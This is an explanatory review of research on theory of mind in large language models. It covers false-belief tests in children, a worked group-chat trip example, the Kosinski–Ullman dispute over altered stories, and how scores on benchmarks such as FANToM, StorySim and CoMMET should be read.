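# Theory of Mind in Large Language Models: Tracking Changing Intentions and Conflicting Perspectives in Conversation

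## What is theory of mind, and what would tracking intentions in a conversation require?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge to other people, and to use these mental states to explain and predict what they do. Someone who sees a colleague patting her pockets outside a locked office and thinks "she wants to get in, and she thought she had her key" is using theory of mind. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes and children since the late 1970s. Since about 2023, computer scientists have asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show something like it.

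*Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* (Premack and Woodruff, 1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" for the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Premack and Woodruff called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. To test for it, they showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

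Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had understood what the actor wanted, but they seriously considered two other explanations. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it, or she might have picked what she would have done herself. Every later test faces the same difficulty. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of a person who opens a door for a colleague. The person may have worked out what the colleague wants, or may open doors for everyone out of habit, and an onlooker cannot tell which.

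### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief is what a person takes to be true, and it can be wrong. A desire is what she would like to be the case. An intention is what she has decided to do. People distinguish desires from intentions quite reliably, and *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) describes three cues they use. The first is content, since a person can want anything, including world peace, but can only intend an action of her own. In the paper's sample of sentences from a news database, the verbs "intend", "plan" and "decide" concerned the agent's own actions 98% of the time, compared with 63% for "want", "wish" and "hope". The second cue is the state's role in reasoning, since desires are usually inputs to deliberation and intentions are its results. The third is commitment, since a person can want to do something, such as scream at her boss,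 even when she has firmly decided not to.

The difference matters in practice to anyone who takes requests, because "let's do the Alps" is a reason to book a trip and "I'd love to see the Alps one day" is not. The account also explains how an intention can change when no desire has. If beliefs and desires together produce an intention, a person who learns that the hotel costs twice what she thought may drop her plan even though she still wants exactly what she wanted yesterday.

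Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. "Ben knows the price" attributes a first-order state to Ben, while "Ana thinks Ben knows the price" attributes a second-order belief to Ana, because her belief is about Ben's mental state. The nesting can continue, though Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

### The false-belief test

Correctly predicting what someone with a true belief will do is weak evidence of theory of mind. If a man's keys are where he left them, anyone who knows where they are can predict where he will look without considering what he believes. Bloom and German (2000) explain that the belief must differ from reality for a correct answer to indicate an understanding that beliefs drive actions.

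The standard test of this kind goes back to Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, he will look in the cupboard, because he still believes the chocolate is there. Wimmer and Perner gave children two stories with this structure. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to where the character would look both times, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains few of the middle group's errors, since in about four-fifths of them the children still remembered where the object had been at the start.

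*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children develop along the same path across countries and versions of the task. The youngest children consistently say that Maxi will look in the drawer, where the chocolate really is, so they are not guessing.

A small addition turns this into a second-order test. Suppose Maxi sees the move through the window, and his mother does not notice him. Maxi now knows that the chocolate is in the drawer, but his mother thinks he believes it is in the cupboard. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used a story like this with 72 children aged five and six, and added a move to a third place so that each kind of mistake would produce a different answer. Only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong ones, 65%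 named the place where the absent child believed the chocolate was, and 29% named where it really was. Most of the children who failed had therefore considered what one person believed, but not what someone else thought that person believed.

Neither a pass nor a failure is easy to interpret. Bloom and German point out that a child can fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs, because the child also has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand the question. And a rule of thumb such as "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass, according to *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). The dispute over language models began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed the classic tests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

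### What a language model has to work with

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a given text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, then train it further to reply as an assistant.

In a conversation, a language model works mainly from the text so far. OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for programmers, describes the input as a list of messages. Each has content and a role, such as developer, user or assistant, and a user's message can also include a name. The name matters when two or more people share a chat. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Dealing with multiple participants using the Responses API (message.name)*, a programmer who ran a group chat reported that the company's newer interface rejected the name field. Whoever builds such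 a chat must then write the speakers' names into the text, or the model will receive several people's wishes as if they all came from one user.

The model cannot see Ben close his laptop, either. At best, the software inserts a line saying that Ben has left. But the transcript usually contains everything the others wrote after he left, so the model is in the position of the child who watched the chocolate move. It has the full story and has to work out what someone with only part of it would believe.

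### A trip for three

Consider a multi-party conversation, that is, one among three or more participants. The events run as follows.

1. Ana opens a group chat with Ben, Chloé and an assistant, and says that the team has €3,000 for a weekend away.
2. Ana asks the assistant to look for a hotel by the beach.
3. Ben says that he wants to go surfing.
4. Chloé does not mind where they go, so long as they can get there by train.
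5. Ben leaves the chat.
6. Chloé reports that the finance office has cut the budget to €2,000.
7. Ana tells the assistant to drop the beach and look for a cabin in the mountains.
8. The assistant suggests two cabins, one of them near a railway station.
9. Ben returns. The chat does not show him what the others wrote while he was away.
10. Ben asks the assistant to go ahead and book a beach hotel.

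| After this event | Ana | Ben | Chloé |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have stated their wishes (1–4) | Knows of €3,000; wants the beach | Knows of €3,000; wants to surf | Knows of €3,000; wants to go by train |
| Ben leaves (5) | As before; knows Ben is away | As before | As before; knows Ben is away |
| The finance office cuts the budget (6) | Knows of €2,000; wants the beach | Believes €3,000, wrongly; wants to surf | Knows of €2,000; wants to go by train |
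| Ana switches (7) | Knows of €2,000; wants the mountains | Believes €3,000 and that Ana wants the beach, both wrongly; wants to surf | Knows of €2,000 and of Ana's switch; wants to go by train |
| Ben returns (9) | As before; knows Ben is back | As before, with both false beliefs | As before; knows Ben is back |
| Ben asks for a booking (10) | As before; knows what Ben asked for | As before; wants the assistant to book a beach hotel | As before; knows what Ben asked for |

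Ben's column hardly changes. His beliefs became false only because the situation changed without his knowledge. Researchers call it an information asymmetry when participants have seen or heard different things. It also produces second-order errors, such as Ben's mistaken belief that Ana thinks the budget is €3,000. The entries in the table are inferences, and some could be wrong if, for example, Ana has phoned Ben in the meantime, or Chloé dislikes mountains but is too polite to say so.

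### Four abilities that can come apart

Filling in Ben's column correctly requires knowing who knows what, which depends on keeping a record of who was present for each message. It doesn't require knowing what anyone wants.

Ana's column instead requires noticing that a person's aim has changed. Her request for a beach hotel is now superseded information, meaning that she has replaced it with another request. The trip is still a weekend for the team, so the assistant would be wrong to start again from nothing. Her user intent is what she wants done now, including every requirement still in force.

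Reading across a row requires tracking each person's aims separately. Ana wants mountains, Ben wants waves, and Chloé wants a train. The statement "the group wants the mountains" is false in every row.

The assistant then has to act on this information. When Ben asks it to book the beach hotel, a sensible assistant holds off, tells him that the budget has fallen and that Ana now wants the mountains, and leaves the decision to the three of them. If Ana's news had been private, telling Ben might have been a mistake.

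Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the rest, as simple shortcuts show. After line 7, a program that always reports the most recently mentioned destination gets Ana's switch right, but it also reports that Ben and Chloé want the mountains, which neither has said. A program that logs arrivals and departures can identify which messages Ben missed without identifying what he wants. A program could fill in the whole table correctly and still book the beach hotel because Ben's instruction was the last one it received.

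In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024), Riemer and colleagues describe this last gap as the difference between literal and functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is correctly stating what someone believes, wants or intends, or predicting what that person will do. Functional theory of mind is choosing one's own actions to suit the other person's behaviour. They criticise current tests of language models for measuring only the literal kind.

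Children acquire the components of theory of mind at different times. In *Want That is Understood Well before Say That*, Perner, Sprung and colleagues tested 79 German-speaking children between two and a half and four and a half. More than 70% could say that a mother wanted her son to go to bed while he was still playing, but the children did much worse when they had to say what someone wrongly thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the usual order in North America and Europe: children first understand that people want different things, then that they believe different things, then that someone may be ignorant of a fact, and only later that someone may believe a falsehood. In China, Japan and Singapore, children usually understand ignorance before they understand differing beliefs. These findings don't predict which tasks will be harder for a language model, since it learns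 in a wholly different way, but they do make it unwise to infer one ability from another without testing both.

### Observer tests and participant tests

Researchers can use the trip example to test a model in two ways. In an observer test, the model reads the finished conversation and answers questions such as "What does Ben believe the budget is?" In a participant test, the model is the assistant in the chat, and researchers score its replies or actions. Most of the well-known tests are observer tests, because they are cheap to run and each question has one right answer.

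Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, score observer and participant tests differently. They score an observer test by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. For a participant test, they score each reply on several aspects, combine those scores, and take a weighted average over the conversation. The aspects depend on the task and might include whether the code runs or whether a distressed person felt heard.

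An observer may also be told things that a participant has to infer. A story states that Maxi left the room, but an assistant in a conversation may have no such statement to rely on. This is one reason why *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ability in third-person reading tests may not carry over to conversations with a user. Gong and colleagues found a similar gap when they took prompting and training methods that had raised the observer-test scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both models from 2024, and tried them in live tasks. The methods brought no statistically significant gain in question answering, coding or document editing, though they did improve GPT-4o's replies in simulated counselling. Participant tests, however, can make the cause of a failure hard to identify. When an assistant books the wrong hotel, the booking alone does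 not show whether it misjudged Ben's beliefs, lost track of Ana's switch or simply followed the last message.

### Reading a score

A test score means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would give. BigToM, a set of test stories listed in the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), offers two answers per question, so chance is 50%. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) offered four, so chance is 25%. The six models it tested scored between 35.7% (Llama 3.2-3B, from 2024) and 63.3% (Llama 3.3-70B, also from 2024). On the crude assumption that a model either has the answer or guesses blindly, the share of answers it has is (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), which is about 14% for the weaker model and 51% for the stronger one.

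Scores below chance are also informative. If Wimmer and Perner's youngest children had picked at random between the two places, they would have got both stories right a quarter of the time. None of them did, which suggests that they were following a consistent wrong rule. A model with the same rule would answer every question about Ben's budget with "€2,000". If half the questions on a test concerned people who were up to date, the model would still score 50% without tracking anyone's beliefs, so results for true and false beliefs need to be reported separately. Control questions also help, because a model that cannot say what the budget is now has failed at reading, and its answer about Ben is not evidence about theory of mind.

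The other standard of comparison is the human baseline, the score that people get on the same questions. It depends on who those people were and how hard they tried. In the human study for *CoMMET* (2026), a test that combines stories with pictures, some participants overthought the questions and others answered too briefly. One participant, asked to explain a character's intention, wrote only that he wanted to show his drawing, and left out that the drawing was in the yellow folder. A marker who requires both details will take points off, even though the participant may have understood the character. A model that habitually gives full answers would lose no points on that question, and could outscore people for that reason alone.

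## Do models pass the classic tests, and do small changes to the story defeat them?

GPT-4 and several later models answer the standard false-belief stories almost without error. Since February 2023, researchers have argued over whether the models work out what the character believes or recognise a kind of story that is common in their training text.

### Kosinski's forty stories

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on 40 false-belief stories. Some had the plot of Maxi's chocolate, in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away. The others were unexpected-contents stories, in which a character reads a container's false label but has never looked inside.

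The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of the stories. The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 solved 90%, and GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

In all 40 stories, however, the character's belief was false, so a model that always assumed the character was mistaken would have got full marks. Kosinski accepted some of the criticism and rebuilt the test. The revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), added three near-copies of each story in which the character's belief was true. In one she opened the bag and looked, in another the label was correct, and in the third a cousin told her what was inside. Kosinski then made eight versions by swapping the two objects in each of these four, and asked about both the facts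 and the character's belief in each version. A model had to get all 16 answers right to solve one task.

The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 60% when he rewrote the stories, and to 20% when he added the true-belief versions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. So the original claim about GPT-3.5 was mostly wrong, while the claim about GPT-4 held up fairly well. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), equates 75% with the performance of six-year-olds. Studies of children don't usually require 16 correct answers in a row, so if anything the comparison understates GPT-4's performance.

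### A clear plastic bag

The best-known criticism came out in the same month as Kosinski's first version. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of the test stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and changed one or two details in each.

In one test, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam cannot see inside, and she reads the label. When GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

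In another version of the story, the bag is clear plastic. Sam sees and recognises the popcorn when she looks at the label, and people trust their eyes over a label, so she believes that the bag contains popcorn. A reader who relies on the familiar pattern, in which a newcomer reads a false label and believes it, would answer "chocolate" instead. When the bag is opaque, reasoning about what Sam sees also leads to "chocolate", so the original story can't be used to distinguish the two methods. With the clear bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

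The table lists all eight of Ullman's alterations. The last four change a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's answer and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is clear plastic | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | No reason to think chocolate | Chocolate, 98% |
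| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | Box | Chest, 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | Box | Basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | Box | Basket, 97% |
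| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket, 99% |

The cat stories are weaker evidence than the popcorn stories. All four keep a sentence saying that John, or both men in the last story, did not know what had happened in the room while they were away. That sentence suggests the wrong answer and could mislead a human reader too. The model's error is much harder to justify in the popcorn story where it answers that Sam would be fooled by a label she wrote herself.

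The model's answers also depended on how Ullman wrote the prompt. When asked to complete a sentence saying that Sam was delighted with the clear bag and loved eating something, GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Adding a space before one sentence of the story made it prefer "chocolate", though the space should have no bearing on what Sam believes.

Ullman and Kosinski disagree about how much a few failures should count against dozens of successes. Ullman compares the model to a machine said to have learned multiplication. If it solves 100 small multiplication problems and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and averaging the results would hide this. Kosinski replied that a handful of chosen failures does not show how often a model fails, and that failures, like successes, can have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. They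 are partly answering different questions. A clear failure on an easy case is serious evidence against the claim that a model has a general method for working out beliefs, but testing whether it usually gets such questions right requires measuring how often it does.

### How often the altered stories defeat a model

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of several GPT models on Kosinski's stories, with and without Ullman's alterations. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, so it largely avoided one of the failures that Ullman found in GPT-3.5. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the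 objects were on the containers instead of in them.

An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two changes. The set was small, with 73 examples of moved objects spread over five kinds of story, so the exact percentages mean little. But a score of zero suggests that the newer model consistently applied a wrong rule, which the older model applied less consistently.

Shapira and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Writers seldom mention things that make no difference, so if a writer mentions that a label is wrong, a character is usually about to be fooled. A model trained on such stories will predict this. Developers also train chatbots to be cooperative, which may lead the chatbots to treat every detail in a question as important. On this account, the model processes the altered story as a badly told version of the normal one.

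The same researchers ran 15 models on six collections of social-reasoning tests, and none did well on all six. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, scored 96% on short scenes about moving triangles and circles. GPT-4 scored 27% on stories about social blunders, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

### Comparisons with adults

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2-70B with people on five kinds of test, running each model 15 times per test. Its studies included 1,907 participants. Both the people and the models got nearly everything right on false belief. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and a set of stories about things such as misdirection, but worse on blunders.

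In one of the blunder stories, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, just after Jill has bought and hung them. The test question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not make this clear, which is strictly true. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models said that the speaker did know. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so its earlier errors came from avoiding a definite answer.

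Llama 2-70B had the opposite problem. It outscored people on the original blunder stories, where the speaker never knows. The researchers then wrote some stories that hinted that the speaker did know and others that gave no hint either way, and Llama's answers did not differ reliably between the two. It had scored well on the original stories by assuming the speaker didn't know, which was always the correct answer there.

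Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) tested longer chains of belief in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words each, with true-or-false statements about, for example, what one character thinks another wants a third to believe. The statements ranged from order 2 to order 6, counting the reader's own mental state as the first, so their order 3 is what other researchers call a second-order belief. They also included statements about plain facts to check reading comprehension. Each of 29,259 British adults judged one statement.

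GPT-4's overall score did not differ significantly from people's. People scored higher at order 5 (98.2% against GPT-4's 82.1%), while GPT-4 scored higher at order 6 (92.9% against 82.1%). According to the abstract, GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at order 6, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The human figures may overstate how well the typical person did, because Street and colleagues took the majority's answer to each statement as the human answer, and a majority can be right even when four in ten people are wrong. Scores also did not fall steadily as the chains grew longer. GPT-4 did better at order 6 than at order 4, and people did better at order 5 than at order 4. There were only 14 different statements at each order, so the wording of individual statements may have affected scores as much as the number of minds in the chain.

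These comparisons settled part of the dispute. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review that Ullman co-wrote, accepts that language models can succeed on tasks designed to test theory of mind in people. It was still unclear why the models had such trouble with the altered stories.

### What goes wrong with the clear bag

Strachan and colleagues gave the altered stories to 757 people as well as to the models. The GPT models did poorly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Failing such a story therefore does not prove that someone lacks a theory of mind. People and models may still fail for different reasons, since a person filling in an online survey may skim past the word "transparent".

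The transparent container also tests knowledge of physics, because a reader has to know that people can see through it. Kosinski had suggested that an older GPT model might fail only because it did not understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time. They used 14 container stories and ran each version 20 times on the June 2023 release of GPT-4.

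| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She reads the label, then looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, so Kosinski's suggestion does not account for GPT-4's failures. Adding that the character looked at the container helped a little, and adding that she recognised the contents helped far more. The extra length of the sentence cannot explain this effect, because accuracy was only 27% when she instead recognised what was written on the *label*. Mentioning just any mental state was not enough either, since accuracy was 56% in a version where she "visualizes" the contents.

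Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns but had something less robust than human theory of mind. That seems right, though the result is a weaker defence of GPT-4 than it first appears. Once the story states that Sam recognises the popcorn, there is very little left to infer about what she believes. GPT-4 failed to infer what a person knows from what she looks at, which is a central part of theory of mind. This also explains how it could do well on Kosinski's controls and badly on Ullman's stories. Kosinski's version states that Sam opens the bag and looks inside.

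### Have the models memorised the answers?

The classic stories appear in many textbooks and articles, so they were almost certainly in the models' training data. But simple recall of old items can't explain the models' successes. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote Kosinski's stories from scratch, and Strachan and colleagues found that models did almost perfectly on newly written false-belief stories too.

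Recall of the *plot* is harder to rule out, because a story with new names and objects still has the old plot. Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories but only 52% on a set that sometimes left out or repeated events, even with second-order questions excluded. They also found that models did best on the oldest test collections. The models may have seen those tests in training, though researchers also make newer tests harder on purpose.

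Kosinski answers that exposure is no objection, because children also seem to develop theory of mind through stories and situations involving people with different beliefs. He also argues that a model that had only memorised an ending could not adapt it to three true-belief versions and their reversals. This is a good reply to the charge of rote recall, but a weaker one to the charge that models have learned a somewhat richer set of associations. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask for controls that test for that possibility, like those researchers use with animals.

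The problem gets worse over time because later models can train on published tests. Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably spoiling his own test by publishing the altered stories. If a model from 2026 gets the clear bag right, it may have learned to reason about what Sam sees, or the story may have been in its training data. Street and colleagues kept their stories out of their paper for this reason.

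### Newer models and newer stories

All of the altered-story results above come from models released by 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review from July 2026, still illustrates the problem with Ullman's GPT-3.5 examples. Evidence on more recent models comes mainly from newly written stories.

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduces StorySim, a program that randomly generates stories around a few fixed events. For example, Bob and Alice might meet in room 4, where Bob sees Alice leave for room 3. Much later, while Bob is elsewhere, Alice moves to room 1. The correct answer to "Where does Bob think Alice is?" is room 3, but a model that always gives her latest location will answer room 1.

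GPT-4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 both scored 100% on the classic story about a hidden toy. On random stories that also had five events, they scored 75% and 87%, respectively. This fits the idea that familiarity helps, but the random stories also ask where a person is, not a toy, which might account for some of the drop.

In a harder version, Getachew and Saparov used stories of 100 events and asked where one character thinks a second character thinks a third one is. They also asked where the third character went after all three had been in the same room, which has the same answer but doesn't mention beliefs. Every model did much worse on the belief question. GPT-5.4, which they ran in March 2026, scored only nine percentage points above GPT-4. The factual question gives some help by telling the model which event to look for. To answer the belief question, the model has to work out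 which event matters, and this is the part that involves theory of mind.

GPT-4 often failed by answering that it did not have enough information, while R1 often ran out of space while reasoning through the story. When models named a wrong room, it was most often the one where the characters had first met, which would be room 4 in the example. A single accuracy figure combines running out of space with misjudging a belief, although these are different kinds of failure. Twelve students who each tried 50 of the StorySim stories got 96% right on average.

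The stories in *CoMMET* are shorter and more like those for children, and the newest models do very well on them. Using text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly for 93% of the stories and GPT-5.4 for 87%, compared with 76% for the human participants.

They did much worse on stories that combined a changed wish with a second-order belief. In one of these, Leo asks his mother for a red toy car, then sees a blue robot and shouts that he wants that instead, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The cars have sold out, so she buys a robot and tells Leo she is sorry that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised when he opens the bag, because he thought she had heard him and took her apology to mean that there were no robots left.

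The most common mistake was to say that Leo believed his mother did not know he had changed his mind, which the reader knows but Leo does not. Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks on 57% of these stories, GPT-5.4 on 48% and people on 25%, so the questions are hard for both models and people. The scores are also unstable. When the researchers added illustrations that contained no necessary information, Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 29% and GPT-5.4 rose to 57%.

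*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for an older model. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of what people would do fitted poorly with its own inferences about what they believed and wanted.

Newer models avoid some of the early failures, and the best of them outscore ordinary people on many short stories. They still do worse when a story is long or involves a belief about another belief. Neither StorySim's published comparisons nor *CoMMET* covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so these results cannot show how much of the weakness remains.

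### What the stories leave out

The story about Sam's bag is seven sentences long, and Sam is a fictional character with no history or habits, so no background knowledge about her could change the answer.

Most of these tests ask only about the moment after the last event. Kosinski came closer to a running conversation by giving GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time. GPT-4 first predicted that Sam would think the bag held popcorn. Its prediction shifted towards chocolate as the story mentioned the label and then that she had not looked inside. But Sam never speaks and nobody speaks to her, whereas in a group chat what people say is often the only sign of what they know.

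## Can models keep track of who knows what when several people talk?

To work out what someone in a group conversation knows, a reader has to notice when she was there and ignore what the others said while she was away.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, designed an observer test of this ability, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

### One missed fact, several questions

The FANToM test has 256 small-talk conversations on topics such as pets and personal growth. An older OpenAI model wrote them and human workers checked them. Each starts with two or three people, and people join or leave as it goes on. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally about her new golden retriever. Then Kailey comes back. The model being tested reads the whole transcript, so it has information that Kailey lacks.

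Kim and colleagues start with a factual question, "What breed is Linda's dog?", and derive from it three kinds of questions about the people in the conversation.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? | Linda, David and Sally |
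| Information access | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David and Sally |

For the belief question, the model either answers in its own words or chooses between two options, one of which assumes Kailey knows the fact she missed. For answerability and information-access questions, it first lists everyone who knows, then answers yes or no for each person. Answerability questions are slightly harder because the model has to find the breed before it can decide who heard it.

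A reader who has understood that Kailey was out of the room should answer all of these questions correctly. When a model gets some right and others wrong, Kim and colleagues call its success "illusory". Their "All" score therefore counts a set of questions only if every answer is correct. The score leaves out belief answers that the model writes in its own words, because the people tested for comparison did not have to write any.

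Those people got 87.5% of the sets completely right. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 got 26.6% when told to think step by step, GPT-3.5 got 3.7%, and Llama 2-70B got 0.4%. When Kim and colleagues retested the same GPT-4 release in October, it got 14.8%.

Some models that were better at stating the facts were worse at stating what an absent person believed, apparently because they gave the fact itself as that person's belief. When listing who knew something, models more often included people who had missed it than left out people who had heard it. Telling models to think step by step made them less likely to include people who had missed it, but made most of them more likely to leave out people who had heard it. Scores also fell when models had to read the whole conversation instead of just the part around the missed fact, so part of the difficulty was finding the relevant lines.

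### What had changed by 2026

An independent rerun in June 2026 used 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets, chosen to preserve the mix of question types and conversation lengths. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The baseline was GPT-4's 2023 score of 12.3%, which overstates the improvement because GPT-4 had reached 26.6% with step-by-step reasoning. The improvement is still large when measured against the higher score.

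The models did much better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing who knew something. Their lists included people who didn't know and left out people who did. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador and how it changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins only afterwards and talks about his own experience. Claude Opus 4.8 answered that Nathaniel knew Josue's story, reasoning that Josue had shared it with the group.

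GPT-5.5 tended to be too cautious about concluding that someone knew something. In another conversation, Tatianna joins Cheyenne, Jada and Cash and explains how she uses the challenges she has overcome to help others. Jada replies that this turns a challenge into an opportunity. Cash heard the whole exchange, but GPT-5.5 answered as though he had to speak before anyone could conclude that he had taken it in. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect in 2023, when it led models to leave out people who knew. Newer models usually reason before they answer, which might be the cause, though the rerun did not test this.

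Some apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the test. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Later Nina arrives and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she doesn't, because she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is at least as good as the official one. Most likely the program that wrote the conversation mixed up the two names and nobody noticed.

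An answer key can also be wrong in ways that are harder to spot. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined ToMi, a large set of computer-generated stories modelled on Maxi's chocolate. In one story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object from a basket to another container. According to the key, Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of people agreed with the key. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because pantries are usually in kitchens, where Ethan could have seen the apple arrive.

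### What an "All" score measures

GPT-5.5's score of 67.4% and the human score of 87.5% are only roughly comparable. The rerun used a fifth of the questions and replaced the original marking rules with a language model, GPT-5.4-nano. The human score comes from the 2023 study, in which computer science students did 32 sets and got 28 completely right. With so few sets, the true human score could plausibly be between about 72% and 95%.

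The people also had fewer questions to get right. For each set, they answered the belief choice and the two lists, while models also had to answer the two kinds of yes-or-no question. The score allows no mistakes, so this difference matters a great deal. If someone gets each kind of question right with probability *p*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all *n* kinds right is *p* to the power *n*. At 90% accuracy, that is 73% for three kinds and 59% for five, a gap of 14 points between two equally good readers.

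The same formula can be used to estimate accuracy on each kind of question from the overall score. GPT-5.5's 67.4% corresponds to 92.4% accuracy on each of five kinds of question, and the students' 87.5% corresponds to 95.6% on each of three. At that accuracy, the students would have scored about 80% on all five. On these assumptions, some 7 or 8 of the 20 points between GPT-5.5 and people come from the number of questions alone. This estimate may still understate the model's disadvantage, because the yes-or-no questions cover every person present. With four people in the chat, a perfect set requires at least eleven separate correct answers.

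This argument depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent, which "All" was meant to test. If a reader either notices Kailey leave and gets every question right, or misses it and gets every question wrong, her "All" score equals her accuracy on a single question, however many questions there are. The students' results were somewhat similar. They got 29 of the 32 sets right on answerability and 29 on information access, but only four sets contained any mistake, so most of the mistakes fell in the same sets.

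GPT-4's mistakes in 2023 were more scattered. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 40.2% of the sets right on answerability and 57.7% right on information access. It would have got both right on 23% of the sets if these successes had been unrelated, and on 40% if they had overlapped as much as possible. Its "All" score of 26.6% is nearer the lower figure, though mistakes on the belief question also lowered it. Kim and colleagues also measured consistency directly by checking whether a model's answers about the same person agreed across the two kinds of question. GPT-4's answers agreed in 73.4% of cases.

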